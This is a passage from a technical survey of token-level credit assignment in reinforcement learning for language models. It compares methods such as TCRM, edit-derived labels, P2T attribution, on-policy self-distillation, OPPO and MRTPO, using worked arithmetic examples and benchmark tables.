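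Dropping the normalising term matters because of its role in training, even though at an entropy of 0.078 it would shift the quantity inside σ by at most 0.016. In the log-ratio form, probabilities must sum to one, which fixes how an answer's total is divided among its tokens. The normalising term would have done the same for Q-RM. Without it, the loss depends only on each answer's average logit, and only the equation for the ideal φ* gives a reason to put the penalty on the wrong digit. The trained logits may still differ usefully between tokens, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they are Q-values.

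The fixed offset is even harder to justify as an approximation. The true γ changes sign when the two answers in a pair swap places, but Q-RM keeps it at 2.0. As a result, two answers with equal average logits each get a probability of 0.12 of beating the other, when the two probabilities should sum to one. In practice γ works as a margin, and the preferred answer needs an average logit 10 points higher just to reach a probability of 0.5. Chen and colleagues chose 2.0 from three candidate values because training worked best with it. That is a reasonable way to set a margin, but using γ as a margin makes Q-RM more similar than its derivation suggests to a 2023 method by Yang and colleagues, which also learns token scores by averaging them over an answer.

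Chen and colleagues acknowledge that preference training yields relative scores, which they use as absolute rewards. They also advise using a large scorer, and most of their experiments pair a 70-billion-parameter scorer with a 3-billion-parameter policy. Separating scoring from writing didn't make Q-RM better at ranking whole answers. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, it picked the better answer 82.2% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a log-ratio scorer and 87.2% for an outcome reward model. Chen and colleagues reply that ranking isn't Q-RM's purpose. In their mathematical experiments, policies trained with Q-RM did outperform policies trained with either alternative.

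### Scores that agree over time

A reward model can also learn from preferences alone and still have a definite target at every token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, starts from the ordinary reward model used in training from human feedback. It produces a number at every token, but the preference loss uses only the last one, and the others are close to noise. His method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), adds two penalties for each answer. If r_k is the score after token k and r_K the score at the end, they are

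lookahead: Σ_k (r_k − r_K)²

smoothness: Σ_k (r_{k−1} − r_k)².

Training treats the later score in each bracket as fixed, so the earlier score moves towards it. As in Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, the squared error makes the best r_k a value, here the average final score over continuations from that point in the training data. The target is the model's own final score, not a correctness label. The score of a single token is the change r_k − r_{k−1}.

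Nikulkov tested whether the scores for only the first halves of two answers could be used to identify the better answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly from the full answers and, after the slash, from the first halves.

| Base model | Ordinary reward model | Log-ratio (DPO) | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
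| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 84.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |

These results support Chen and colleagues' complaint better than their own RewardBench figures do. The log-ratio scorers ranked full answers 6 to 11 points less accurately than ordinary reward models, while TCRM was almost as accurate as the ordinary models. But the log-ratio scorers did better on half-answers from some of the smaller models, so a separate scorer isn't always more accurate on unfinished text.

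The data were general preference pairs, and the method does less well on mathematics. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, a TCRM scorer trained on labels for final answers reached an average F1 score of 44.9. A log-ratio scorer trained on the same data reached 43.2, and a 72-billion-parameter step-level PRM trained on step labels reached 78.3. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same step-labelled family scored 73.5, so size doesn't explain the gap. When Nikulkov trained TCRM on the general preference pairs instead, its score fell to 23.7.

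TCRM needs no new labels and no change to the model's architecture. It can also save computation, because the same frozen model can replace PPO's value network. This replacement cut peak memory by 27% in Nikulkov's experiments. However, every token score inherits the errors and preferences in the final score. For example, a model that answers "It is Rome" when asked for the capital of Italy loses reward on the opening words, because the scorer gives direct answers higher scores.

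The scores also only approximate values. Nikulkov found that when an intermediate score is high, the final score tends to be higher still, so the intermediate scores respond too weakly to the preceding text. The score often jumps sharply at the end token, so part of the reward still arrives late. Stronger penalties don't fix this, because they eventually worsen the ranking of full answers. Nikulkov suspects that rewards for single tokens may be too noisy for reinforcement learning and suggests adding them up over sentences or steps.

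### Labels from edited answers

The scorers described so far have to infer which token was at fault. Another approach is to have a stronger language model fix a poor answer with as few changes as possible, and then treat the words it changed as the ones at fault.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, give the example of a question about the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The answer names oxygen, silicon and iron, and the revision replaces iron with aluminum. A program can find the change by computing the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the revision. If word i of the original is the same as word j of the revision, D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1).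 Otherwise

D(i, j) = 1 + min[ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) ],

where the three options are a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. Tracing the cheapest path back from the end shows which words changed. For the first sentence of the answer the distance is 1, and if each word is one token, the labels are as follows.

| Original | Label | Revision | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and | neutral | (unchanged) | neutral |
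| iron | negative | aluminum | positive |

*TLCR* (Token-Level Continuous Reward, 2024) trains a separate model, the discriminator, to score tokens. To produce the training labels, GPT-4 compares a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, works out why the first is better, and revises the second as little as possible. The edits are used to label tokens as positive, negative or neutral, and the discriminator learns to predict these labels, with targets of 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. During reinforcement learning, each token gets a reward of 2D − 1, where D is the discriminator's probability that the token is positive. A token with D = 0.1 gets −0.8, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0. The reward is therefore closer to zero when the discriminator is less certain, whereas earlier methods gave a fixed +1 or −1.

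Xu and colleagues don't classify tokens. They had Claude-2 edit the less preferred answers and trained a scorer to prefer each revision to its original, using average token rewards as Q-RM does. Since the two texts share most of their words, the shared rewards roughly cancel, and the loss falls mainly on the changed tokens:

L ≈ −log σ[ (1/T′) Σ_new r − (1/T) Σ_old r ],

where T′ and T are the lengths of the revision and the original, and the sums cover the inserted and the replaced tokens. The cancellation is exact only if the texts have equal length and an unchanged word earns the same reward in both, although the text before it may differ. The label is still a preference between two answers, but the pair is so closely matched that few tokens can explain it.

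In both methods, the label records what a language model rewrote. Each edited answer requires a call to a strong and usually proprietary model. *TLCR* set aside 40% of a dataset of 112,000 pairs for training its scorer, which would take about 45,000 revisions. Xu and colleagues assume that every edit is an improvement, so when the model changes wording needlessly, the original words are wrongly labeled negative.

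Even perfect editing would mislabel some tokens, because an edit distance doesn't separate a mistake from its consequences. In Xu and colleagues' example, the original answer goes on to describe what iron does in rocks and in the Earth's core. The revision has to replace that passage with one about aluminum, so words in a reasonable description of iron are labeled negative. In the line "12 × 7 = 74", correcting the result to 84 changes only the "7", which is the token with the negative advantage. But any later line that uses 74 would also have to change, and the tokens changed there would be labeled negative too. Omissions cause the opposite error, because the editor inserts the missing text and no token in the original gets a negative label.

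Xu and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of the edits from that of the token scores. They trained LLaMA-7B to follow general instructions and had Claude compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained with ordinary PPO won 46.5% of the comparisons. Using a reward model trained on the edited pairs, but still giving one reward per answer, raised this to 51.2%, and token rewards raised it to 51.6%. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points. Nearly all the gain therefore came from better preference data, and the experiment gives no clear evidence that scoring tokens helped.

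### Labels written by a language model

A language model can also grade each word directly. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation*, used this method to train a model that suggests web searches from a user's search history. Llama 3 70B gave each word in a suggested query a 2 if it was relevant to the history, a 1 if it was irrelevant and a 0 if it was only a separator such as a comma. The researchers had it grade words rather than tokens because different models split words into tokens differently, then copied each word's grade to all its tokens. This is harmless for search terms, but in arithmetic both digits of "74" would get the same grade even if only the "7" were wrong.

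In the experiment on public data, the scorer learned to predict these grades from 10,000 labelled examples. A second loss pulled the average of its token scores towards Llama's grade for the whole query, which Ouyang and colleagues consider less noisy. Each label is Llama's estimate of a word's relevance, not a measurement of how the word affected the result. Labelling each query requires a pass through a large open model.

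The grading scale also encourages longer outputs, because the grades serve as rewards and even an irrelevant word earns 1. Ouyang and colleagues therefore multiply the rewards by a factor that falls towards zero beyond a suggested length. Outputs still grew too long with a weak version of this penalty, so a stronger one was needed.

On public search logs, 50.0% of the suggestions from the policy trained on token rewards were relevant, compared with 47.65% for ordinary PPO. Llama-70B judged relevance, so a policy that had learned the labelling model's particular preferences would also score well.

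### Errors planted in summaries

Token labels are easiest to get when researchers insert the errors themselves. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) trained models to write summaries that stay faithful to a document. Their data came from FAVA, a collection of model-written summaries with errors inserted, such as "October" in place of "November". Every token inside an inserted error is labeled 0, and every other token is labeled 1. This method labels tokens directly and requires only generating the corrupted text, but the inserted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own.

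Their method, TOPL, trains a language model to predict these labels through a small output layer called the scoring head. The training uses a technique called LoRA, which keeps most of the model's weights frozen and changes only a small set of added weights. Huang and colleagues then discard the scoring head, merge the added weights into the model and use the model to write summaries as usual. They never use the scores as rewards. Learning to score improves the model's writing, which goes against the idea that scoring and writing belong in separate models.

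They tested the summaries on 11 datasets unlike the training data. A fact-checking model scored each sentence against its document, and the table gives the average on a scale of 0 to 100. TLDR is an earlier method that also trains on a label for each token. Unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of the tokens labelled as errors.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
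| TOPL | 87.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| TOPL with one label per summary | 84.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1 | 85.6 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 84.7 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| TLDR | 85.3 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| Unlikelihood training | 83.7 | 86.6 | 83.0 |

The comparison between the top two rows is the most informative, because the objective is the same and the main difference is how precisely the labels locate errors. Token labels raised the score by 2.4 to 4.8 points. TOPL's lead over other methods is smaller and less consistent. Unlikelihood training did slightly better on Llama, and on summaries like those in the training data, TOPL with Gemma scored 81.2, below DPO at 84.8 and ordinary fine-tuning at 83.7. In translation, where Huang and colleagues took their labels from existing annotations of word quality, TOPL scored 93.0 on unfamiliar text and TLDR scored 92.3.

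In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones. Qwen3-8B still wrote more faithful summaries than before training, so part of its gain can't come from information about errors. Random labels substantially lowered the scores of Llama and Gemma, so their results are better evidence that the labels matter.

Huang and colleagues leave reasoning to future work. Planted errors would be harder to label in reasoning than in summaries. A wrong month in a summary is wrong whatever follows, and a reader can check it against the document. But if someone changes 84 to 74 in a worked solution, a later line that uses 74 follows correctly from a false number, while one that uses 84 is true but contradicts the changed line. Nikulkov likewise notes that correctness has no clear definition once a solution has gone wrong.

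## Splitting an existing reward across tokens, and using a teacher's probabilities

Every scorer described so far had to be trained before it could score tokens. Some methods avoid this training by dividing an existing reward model's score for a step or a whole answer among its tokens. Others compare two sets of probabilities for the same tokens, such as those from a strong teacher model and the model being trained.

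### P2T: dividing a step score by influence

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces P2T (process-to-token), a method that starts from an already trained step-level PRM.

1. The PRM reads the answer up to the end of a step and gives the step a score R_s, positive for a good step and negative for a bad one.
2. The influence Iᵢ of a token is R_s minus the score that the step would get with a null token in its place. The null token is the PRM's padding token, which almost never occurs inside reasoning, so the swap roughly deletes the token's content. A negative influence means that the token lowered the score.
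3. Computing this exactly would take one extra run of the PRM per token. P2T approximates it using the token's embedding eᵢ, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the PRM. The gradient ∇R_s gives the rate at which the score changes as those numbers change, so Iᵢ ≈ ∇R_s · (eᵢ − e_null). One forward and one backward pass through the PRM yield the influences of all the tokens in a step.
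4. P2T ignores the signs and converts the sizes into shares, wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|, where the sum covers the tokens of the step.
5. The token's reward is rᵢ = R_s + η wᵢ R_s, with η = 0.5 by default.
6. The trainer adds this reward to the answer's GRPO advantage.

Suppose the PRM gives "12 × 7 = 74" a score of −1 and the table shows the influences, which are made up for illustration. The last column adds the GRPO credit of −1.22 from the earlier example.

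| Token | Influence | Share | P2T reward | With GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.2 | 0.10 | −1.050 | −2.27 |
| × | −0.1 | 0.05 | −1.025 | −2.25 |
| 7 | −0.2 | 0.10 | −1.050 | −2.27 |
| = | +0.1 | 0.05 | −1.025 | −2.25 |
| 7 | −0.9 | 0.45 | −1.225 | −2.45 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −1.125 | −2.35 |

The wrong "7" gets the heaviest penalty, but after the GRPO credit its penalty is only about 9% heavier than the equals sign's. Every token first receives the full step score, and the influences decide only how to split a further −0.5. The six rewards therefore total −6.5, so P2T doesn't divide the −1 among the tokens. Wu and colleagues keep the full step score as a baseline because the influences are noisy, and the baseline limits the damage a bad estimate can do.

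Because the rule doesn't distinguish positive from negative influence, the equals sign in the table gets a slightly larger penalty than the baseline of −1, even though it raised the step's score. With an influence of +0.9, it would have received the same penalty as the wrong digit. Wu and colleagues tried a rule that uses the sign of the influence, but it trained a slightly worse policy, perhaps because the positive and negative terms within a step don't balance.

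The conference version of Wu and colleagues' paper instead computed the shares with a softmax over the signed influences, which gives the smallest share to the most negative influence. With the influences above and that version's default strength of 0.6, the wrong "7" would get −1.05 and the equals sign −1.14, so the equals sign would be penalized more, the opposite of what the method is meant to do. Both versions report the same accuracies for the main text models, so it is unclear which rule produced them.

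### Gradients from a judge, and attention weights

P2T depends on a good step-level PRM, which may not exist for open-ended tasks such as medical advice. There the reward often comes from a language-model judge, which reads an answer and outputs "True" or "False" for each item on a list of criteria. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, apply gradients to this verdict. For each token they compute

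bₜ = eₜ · ∇ log p(verdict),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the token's embedding eₜ. This is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the embedding to zero, so a vector of zeros plays the part of P2T's null token. A softmax turns these numbers into shares that sum to one, and each token's reward is its share of the answer's reward. Unlike P2T, Grad2Reward adds no baseline, so the token rewards sum exactly to the original reward.

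The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so improvements can't come from a stronger model's knowledge. The method computes token scores only for criteria that the judge marks "True". An answer that fails a criterion gets no reward for it, and the method doesn't identify which tokens were responsible. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 after training with Grad2Reward and 65.9 after training with GRPO on undivided rewards.

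Attention-based credit (ABC), the method of *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, doesn't need a backward pass. A typical reward model combines information from many tokens using attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that set how much each token contributes to the next stage of the computation. ABC uses these weights to divide the answer's reward among its tokens. *SCAR* (2025) criticizes the weights as a heuristic proxy for importance and instead proposes Shapley values, an idea from game theory that credits each segment of text with its average effect on the reward over all combinations of the other segments. The computation needed for exact values grows quickly, since even a line of six tokens has 64 combinations.

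*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents redistribution as a form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. This is true as long as each answer's total reward stays the same, but the updates can still give a token the wrong credit. The usual update credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, which assumes that earlier rewards were already fixed when the policy wrote it. When a reward for the whole answer is split across its tokens, however, even the earlier tokens' shares depend on how the answer ends. Suppose the last token decides whether the answer earns 1 or 0, and the judge's gradients assign that token a tenth of the reward. The update then treats the token as changing the reward by 0.1, when it actually changes it by 1.

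### What attribution can show about causes

A large influence shows that the scorer's output is sensitive to a token. It doesn't show that the token caused the answer to fail, because the scorer may be sensitive to the wrong things. If a judge gives informal wording lower scores, attribution will assign the penalty to the informal words.

Even with a perfect scorer, influence and advantage measure different things. The advantage depends on what the policy might write next, while attribution removes the token and keeps the rest of the text. Replacing "12" with a null token turns the line into "× 7 = 74", which is neither right nor wrong. The score may well change, so "12" can have a large influence even though its advantage is zero.

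Removing one token at a time also fails when a step contains two separate mistakes. Correcting either one leaves the step wrong, so both may have an influence close to zero. P2T would then scale up the small influences that remain until the shares sum to one. It also divides each step's score only among the tokens of that step, so a later line that merely uses 74 can be penalised for the original mistake, as with labels from edited answers.

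The approximation adds its own errors, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and swapping one token for another is a large change. The choice of null token also matters. When Wu and colleagues replaced the padding token with the marker that ends a chat turn, the resulting policy did no better than one trained on undivided step scores. They suggest that this marker affects the score because a PRM associates it with a finished answer.

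### A teacher's probabilities as token rewards

A second language model can provide token scores without producing any reward at all. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher, usually a larger model, computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. The reward for a token is

r(sₜ, aₜ) = log π_teacher(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_student(aₜ | sₜ).

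Suppose the student gives the wrong "7" a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.02. The reward is log(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0. If the student had written the correct "8", to which the student gives 0.60 and the teacher 0.98, the reward would have been about +0.49.

Older forms of distillation train the student on text that the teacher wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the student then gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Scoring the student's own answers fixes this. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) lists Gemma 2 and the smaller Qwen3 models among the released models that already use this technique. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching Qwen3's results on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning.

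Thinking Machines Lab's loss is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At each position it equals the average of −r over the tokens the student might write, so raising the average reward brings the student closer to the teacher. But the reward measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness. A student that writes "so" where the teacher would write "therefore" loses reward for a harmless choice. The standard update also credits each token only with its own reward and ignores its effect on later tokens, so the log-ratio here is a reward, not an advantage.

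### The same model as its own teacher

A model can act as its own teacher if the trainer gives it extra information. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) does this with a method called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The student's prompt contains only the problem, while the teacher's prompt also contains a reference solution. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token of that answer. The gradient passes only through the student.

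*Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives OPSD's full loss, which is a forward KL divergence. It compares the student and teacher over the whole vocabulary and raises each token's probability in the student according to the teacher's, so it provides dense supervision without using the log-ratio as a reward. SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), uses the reverse KL divergence, which does yield the log-ratio.

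SDPO's extra information can also be feedback on the student's attempt, such as a compiler error or a failed test. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a program that used a set where the order of the elements mattered. With the feedback in its prompt, the same model gave "set" a lower probability and "dict", which keeps the order, a higher one.

Bayes' rule explains why such a ratio might measure credit. Among all the ways in which the student might continue, consider only those that end correctly. The probability of a token within this group, divided by its ordinary probability, equals the value after the token divided by the value before it:

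P(aₜ | sₜ, success) / P(aₜ | sₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) / V(sₜ).

In the running example, the log-ratio is log(0.05/0.60), or −2.48, for the wrong "7" and zero for the other five tokens. An ideal self-teacher would therefore single out the wrong digit. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions earlier reinforcement learning work that used a related idea, valuing an action by how much more likely it becomes once the future is known.

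A model with the solution in its prompt only approximates this ideal. It may write more briefly or skip steps because it already has the solution, and the ratio then penalises ordinary working. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* tested this by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem. The findings suggest that part of the signal comes from how added text changes the teacher's behaviour, not from the right answer. *B-OPSD* (2026) gives the teacher a brief about the problem, written by the model itself, instead of a solution.

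*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) takes the numerator from the current policy with the correct answer in its prompt and the denominator from the frozen starting model. Whether training encourages an answer depends on the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer after its own reasoning. The token signal only adjusts the resulting advantage up or down, by less than the advantage's own size, so it can never reverse the direction of an update.

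All these signals resemble the log-ratio reward of PRIME, but the probabilities come from different places.

| Method | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Scorer trained on outcome labels | Frozen starting model |
| On-policy distillation | Separate teacher | Student |
| SDPO | Student's model with feedback in the prompt | Student |
| GeneralThinker | Policy with the answer in the prompt | Frozen starting model |

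Yuan and colleagues' proposition applies to every row, so the accuracy of the scores depends on the source of the numerator's information about good tokens. That source is thousands of labelled answers in PRIME and the text in the prompt in SDPO. SDPO also depends on the model's ability to use that text, so a model that can't follow a solution in its prompt won't be a useful teacher for that problem.

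### OPPO: adding up the evidence

A ratio at one token says nothing about whether the answer was already lost. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, combine the ratios into a running estimate of the value. They work with the log-odds ℓ = log[V/(1 − V)], because Bayes' rule then becomes a simple addition:

ℓₜ₊₁ = ℓₜ + log λₜ, where λₜ = P(aₜ | sₜ, success) / P(aₜ | sₜ, failure).

Converting back to probabilities with the logistic function σ gives the advantage,

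Aₜ = σ(ℓₜ₊₁) − σ(ℓₜ).

The starting value is the share of the group's answers that were correct, moved slightly towards one half. Six correct answers out of ten give 0.58. When λₜ is close to 1, the advantage is approximately

Aₜ ≈ Vₜ (1 − Vₜ) log λₜ.

The factor V(1 − V) is largest when success and failure are equally likely. It is 0.24 before the wrong digit, where V is 0.60, and about 0.05 after it, where V is 0.05, so a disagreement after the wrong digit counts about a fifth as much as the same disagreement before it.

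Neither probability in λₜ is available, so Li and colleagues replace the numerator with the probability a model gives the token when the correct answer is in its prompt, and the denominator with the probability the same model gives it without the answer. The model can be the policy itself (Self-OPPO) or a larger frozen one (Teacher-OPPO).

The substitute for the denominator works well when success is unlikely, since almost all continuations fail, but it becomes less accurate as the value rises. For the wrong "7", the true λ is 0.035, which lowers the value from 0.60 to 0.05. Even with a perfect numerator, OPPO's ratio is 0.083, which lowers the value only to 0.11, so the advantage is −0.49 instead of −0.55. The error is larger when a token raises the value. For example, a token that made success certain should raise the value from 0.60 to 1, but OPPO's estimate would rise only to 0.71.

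The final step keeps only the size of Aₜ and takes the sign from the answer's GRPO advantage, which Li and colleagues call direction anchoring. Without it, a token in a wrong answer would get a positive reward just for resembling the correct answer. But direction anchoring also discards information, as P2T does when it ignores signs. If a token in a failed answer raised the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.60, it gets the same penalty as if it had lowered the chance from 0.60 to 0.30. OPPO then subtracts the group's average from every advantage, which can turn a small penalty into a reward.

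The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training, on the MATH-500 test set and on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems.

| Training signal | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 46.4 |
| SDPO | 74.6 | 48.2 |
| Self-OPPO | 76.0 | 49.5 |
| Self-OPPO without the running value | 74.5 | 46.8 |
| Self-OPPO without anchoring | 71.8 | 43.0 |
| Log-ratio alone, without running value or clipping | 73.6 | 46.5 |
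| Teacher-OPPO, 32-billion-parameter scorer | 77.4 | 51.3 |

The log-ratio alone adds very little to GRPO, and most of Self-OPPO's gain depends on how it weights and constrains the ratios. Teacher-OPPO's result is less informative about the method because the larger model's knowledge also contributes. A three-point difference on AIME is only about one problem.

### MRTPO: replaying an answer under two prompts

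In direction anchoring, the outcome reward determines whether an answer is rewarded or penalised, and the second set of probabilities is used only to divide the credit among tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this division for tasks with several rewards. A database query, for example, may earn one reward for its format, one for running without an error and one for returning the right result. The paper's baseline, GDPO, normalises each reward separately but spreads each one evenly over the answer.

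Their method, MRTPO, first writes down the information behind each reward, such as the required format, the database's error message or the correct query. The policy then reads its own finished answer under two prompts. One contains all of this information, and the other omits the part that belongs to reward k. At each token, MRTPO measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. If q is this distance and q̄ its average over the answer, the token's weight for reward k is

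w = (1 − β) + β q/q̄, with β = 0.5.

A token with four times the average distance gets a weight of 2.5, and one with zero distance gets 0.5. The trainer multiplies the advantage for each reward by these weights and adds the results. The weights average to one, so they don't change the total credit from each reward. In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, a query refers to a table named "telefone" that doesn't exist. Omitting the error message changes the policy's predictions mainly at that word, so most of the penalty for the failed query falls there.

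Comparing two long prompts that differ by a single item is more careful than comparing a bare prompt with an expanded one, because it reduces the effect of simply adding text, which complicates self-distillation. But the distance has no sign, so it can show that the item is relevant to a token but not whether the token was right or wrong.

Instruction-following tasks allow a direct check because the program that tests a constraint reads a known part of the answer. When the instruction was to end with a given phrase, that phrase made up about 4% of the tokens and received about 40% of the distance. Across all satisfied constraints, the relevant part made up about a tenth of the answer and received about 30% of the distance. Much of the distance therefore falls on other tokens, though far less than if it were spread evenly.

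The gains in training are modest. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes database queries, MRTPO averaged 73.2% accuracy, against 71.6% for GDPO. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each answer, accuracy fell to 71.0%, so the gain depended on giving credit to the right tokens. MRTPO also made each training step take 10% to 20% longer. Zhai and colleagues tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on database queries, instructions and tool calls, tasks in which a mistake is often in a few identifiable words. They did not test long mathematical reasoning.

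## The case for scoring steps instead of tokens

Most of the methods described so far give credit to single tokens, but advocates of step scoring think credit should go to whole reasoning steps. He and Li (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*. To learn when a student model gains more from keeping its own reasoning than from copying a teacher's, they measure the advantage of the student's step and of the teacher's replacement for it. In both cases, the student writes everything that follows.

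He and Li accept that a single token has a well-defined advantage. They object that measuring it takes too many samples, that it depends on how the model's vocabulary happens to split the text, and that a token is rarely a complete piece of reasoning.

### How many continuations an advantage needs

Suppose a trainer estimates an advantage by sampling N continuations from the text before an action and N from the text after it. If the true values are p before and q after, the estimate is right on average and its variance is

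[ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / N ≤ 1/(2N).

This limit is the same for a token as for a step. The difference lies in the size of the effect, Δ = q − p, that the trainer has to detect. He and Li use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of samples can stray from its true value:

Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−Nε²/2).

The estimate can have the wrong sign only if its error is at least as large as the effect. Setting ε to the size of Δ, and allowing an error probability of α, gives a sufficient number of continuations from each state:

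N ≥ (2/Δ²) log(2/α).

For a step with an effect of 0.2 and an error probability of 5%, this comes to about 185 continuations. The advantages of a step's m tokens add up to the advantage of the step, so if all tokens have equal shares, each has an effect of Δ/m and requires m² times as many continuations. With 20 tokens, each has an effect of 0.01 and requires about 74,000 continuations.

There are also m times as many tokens as steps, so the total number of continuations grows by a factor of about m³. For an answer with ten such steps, scoring the steps takes about 2,000 continuations from 11 states, while scoring the 200 tokens takes about 15 million from 201 states.

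The formula gives a number of continuations that is certain to be enough, but fewer may be enough. The usual normal approximation gives about 33 continuations for a step that lowers the value from 0.60 to 0.40, and about 13,000 for one that lowers it from 0.60 to 0.59. The second drop is 20 times smaller, so it still takes about 20², or 400, times as many continuations.

Sampling at every token takes a lot of compute, even when the trainer looks only for large effects. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took one answer from each of seven models to each of 230 mathematics problems, and sampled 64 continuations after every token. This took 4,047 GPU-hours, about two and a half per answer, and the test could detect only drops in value of at least 0.18.

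But measuring steps also takes a lot of compute. In He and Li's experiment, the student model, a Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, had a mean step advantage of +0.032 in correct answers and −0.021 in wrong ones. Individual steps can have larger effects, since positive and negative ones partly cancel in these means. But by He and Li's formula, guaranteeing the right sign for an effect of 0.03 would take about 8,200 continuations per state. They used 128, which is enough only for effects above 0.24. They based their conclusions on averages over 30,000 steps, which took 11.5 million continuations. The compute required is therefore also an argument against scoring individual steps by sampling.

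### Diffuse and concentrated credit

He and Li acknowledge that the m² penalty arises only when credit is diffuse, meaning that many tokens share a step's effect. Credit can also be concentrated on a few tokens. In the line "12 × 7 = 74", the wrong "7" accounts for the whole advantage of −0.55. Measuring an effect of that size takes about 25 continuations per state, whether the trainer is scoring the token or the step. Scoring all six tokens takes more continuations in total, but only because it involves seven states instead of two.

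A search can reduce even that amount of computation. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes Pivotal Token Search, which splits an answer in two, measures how much the value changes over each part, and keeps splitting only the parts with a large change. For an answer of 200 tokens with one sharp drop, the search evaluates about ten states, roughly as many as scoring ten steps. It can miss a token if a rise and a fall in value within the same part cancel out.

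*STARE* (2026), a paper on keeping a policy's entropy stable in training, assumes that credit is always diffuse. In its analysis, the choice between any two tokens can change an answer's expected advantage by at most a constant divided by the answer's length. That can't be true in general, because doubling an answer's length doesn't halve the effect of writing "7" instead of "8" after the equals sign.

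There is also a mathematical reason to expect uneven credit. The value before a token is an average over everything the policy might write next, including that token. It follows that

A(s, a) = [1 − π(a | s)] × [value after a − average value after the alternatives].

Because values lie between 0 and 1, a token that the policy writes with probability 0.999 can change the value by at most 0.001. If a step changes the value by 0.2 and 17 of its 20 tokens are that predictable, the other three must account for at least 0.183 of the change. If those three contribute equally, each needs about 2,000 continuations instead of 74,000. Across Ko and colleagues' seven models, 64% to 78% of all tokens had a probability above 0.99. But *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can be uncertain about wording that has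 little effect on correctness.

Even when credit is spread over all the tokens in a step, scoring a token often takes fewer than m² times as many samples as scoring the step. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *CreditFilter* that token advantages at different positions are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up. Over a whole answer, the sum is V(1 − V), or 0.24 when the chance of success at the prompt is 0.60. The average squares also add up within a step. If 20 tokens contribute equally to that sum, a typical token effect is 1/√20 of a typical step effect, rather than 1/20, because positive and negative effects partly cancel. Each token in a step of m tokens then needs m times as many samples as the step, and the total number of samples grows by a factor of m² instead of m³.

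| How the effect of a 20-token step arises | Token effect | Continuations per state |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, all with the same sign | 0.01 | 74,000 |
| Equal sizes, random signs, typical step effect 0.2 | 0.045 | 3,700 |
| One token has the whole effect | 0.2 | 185 |

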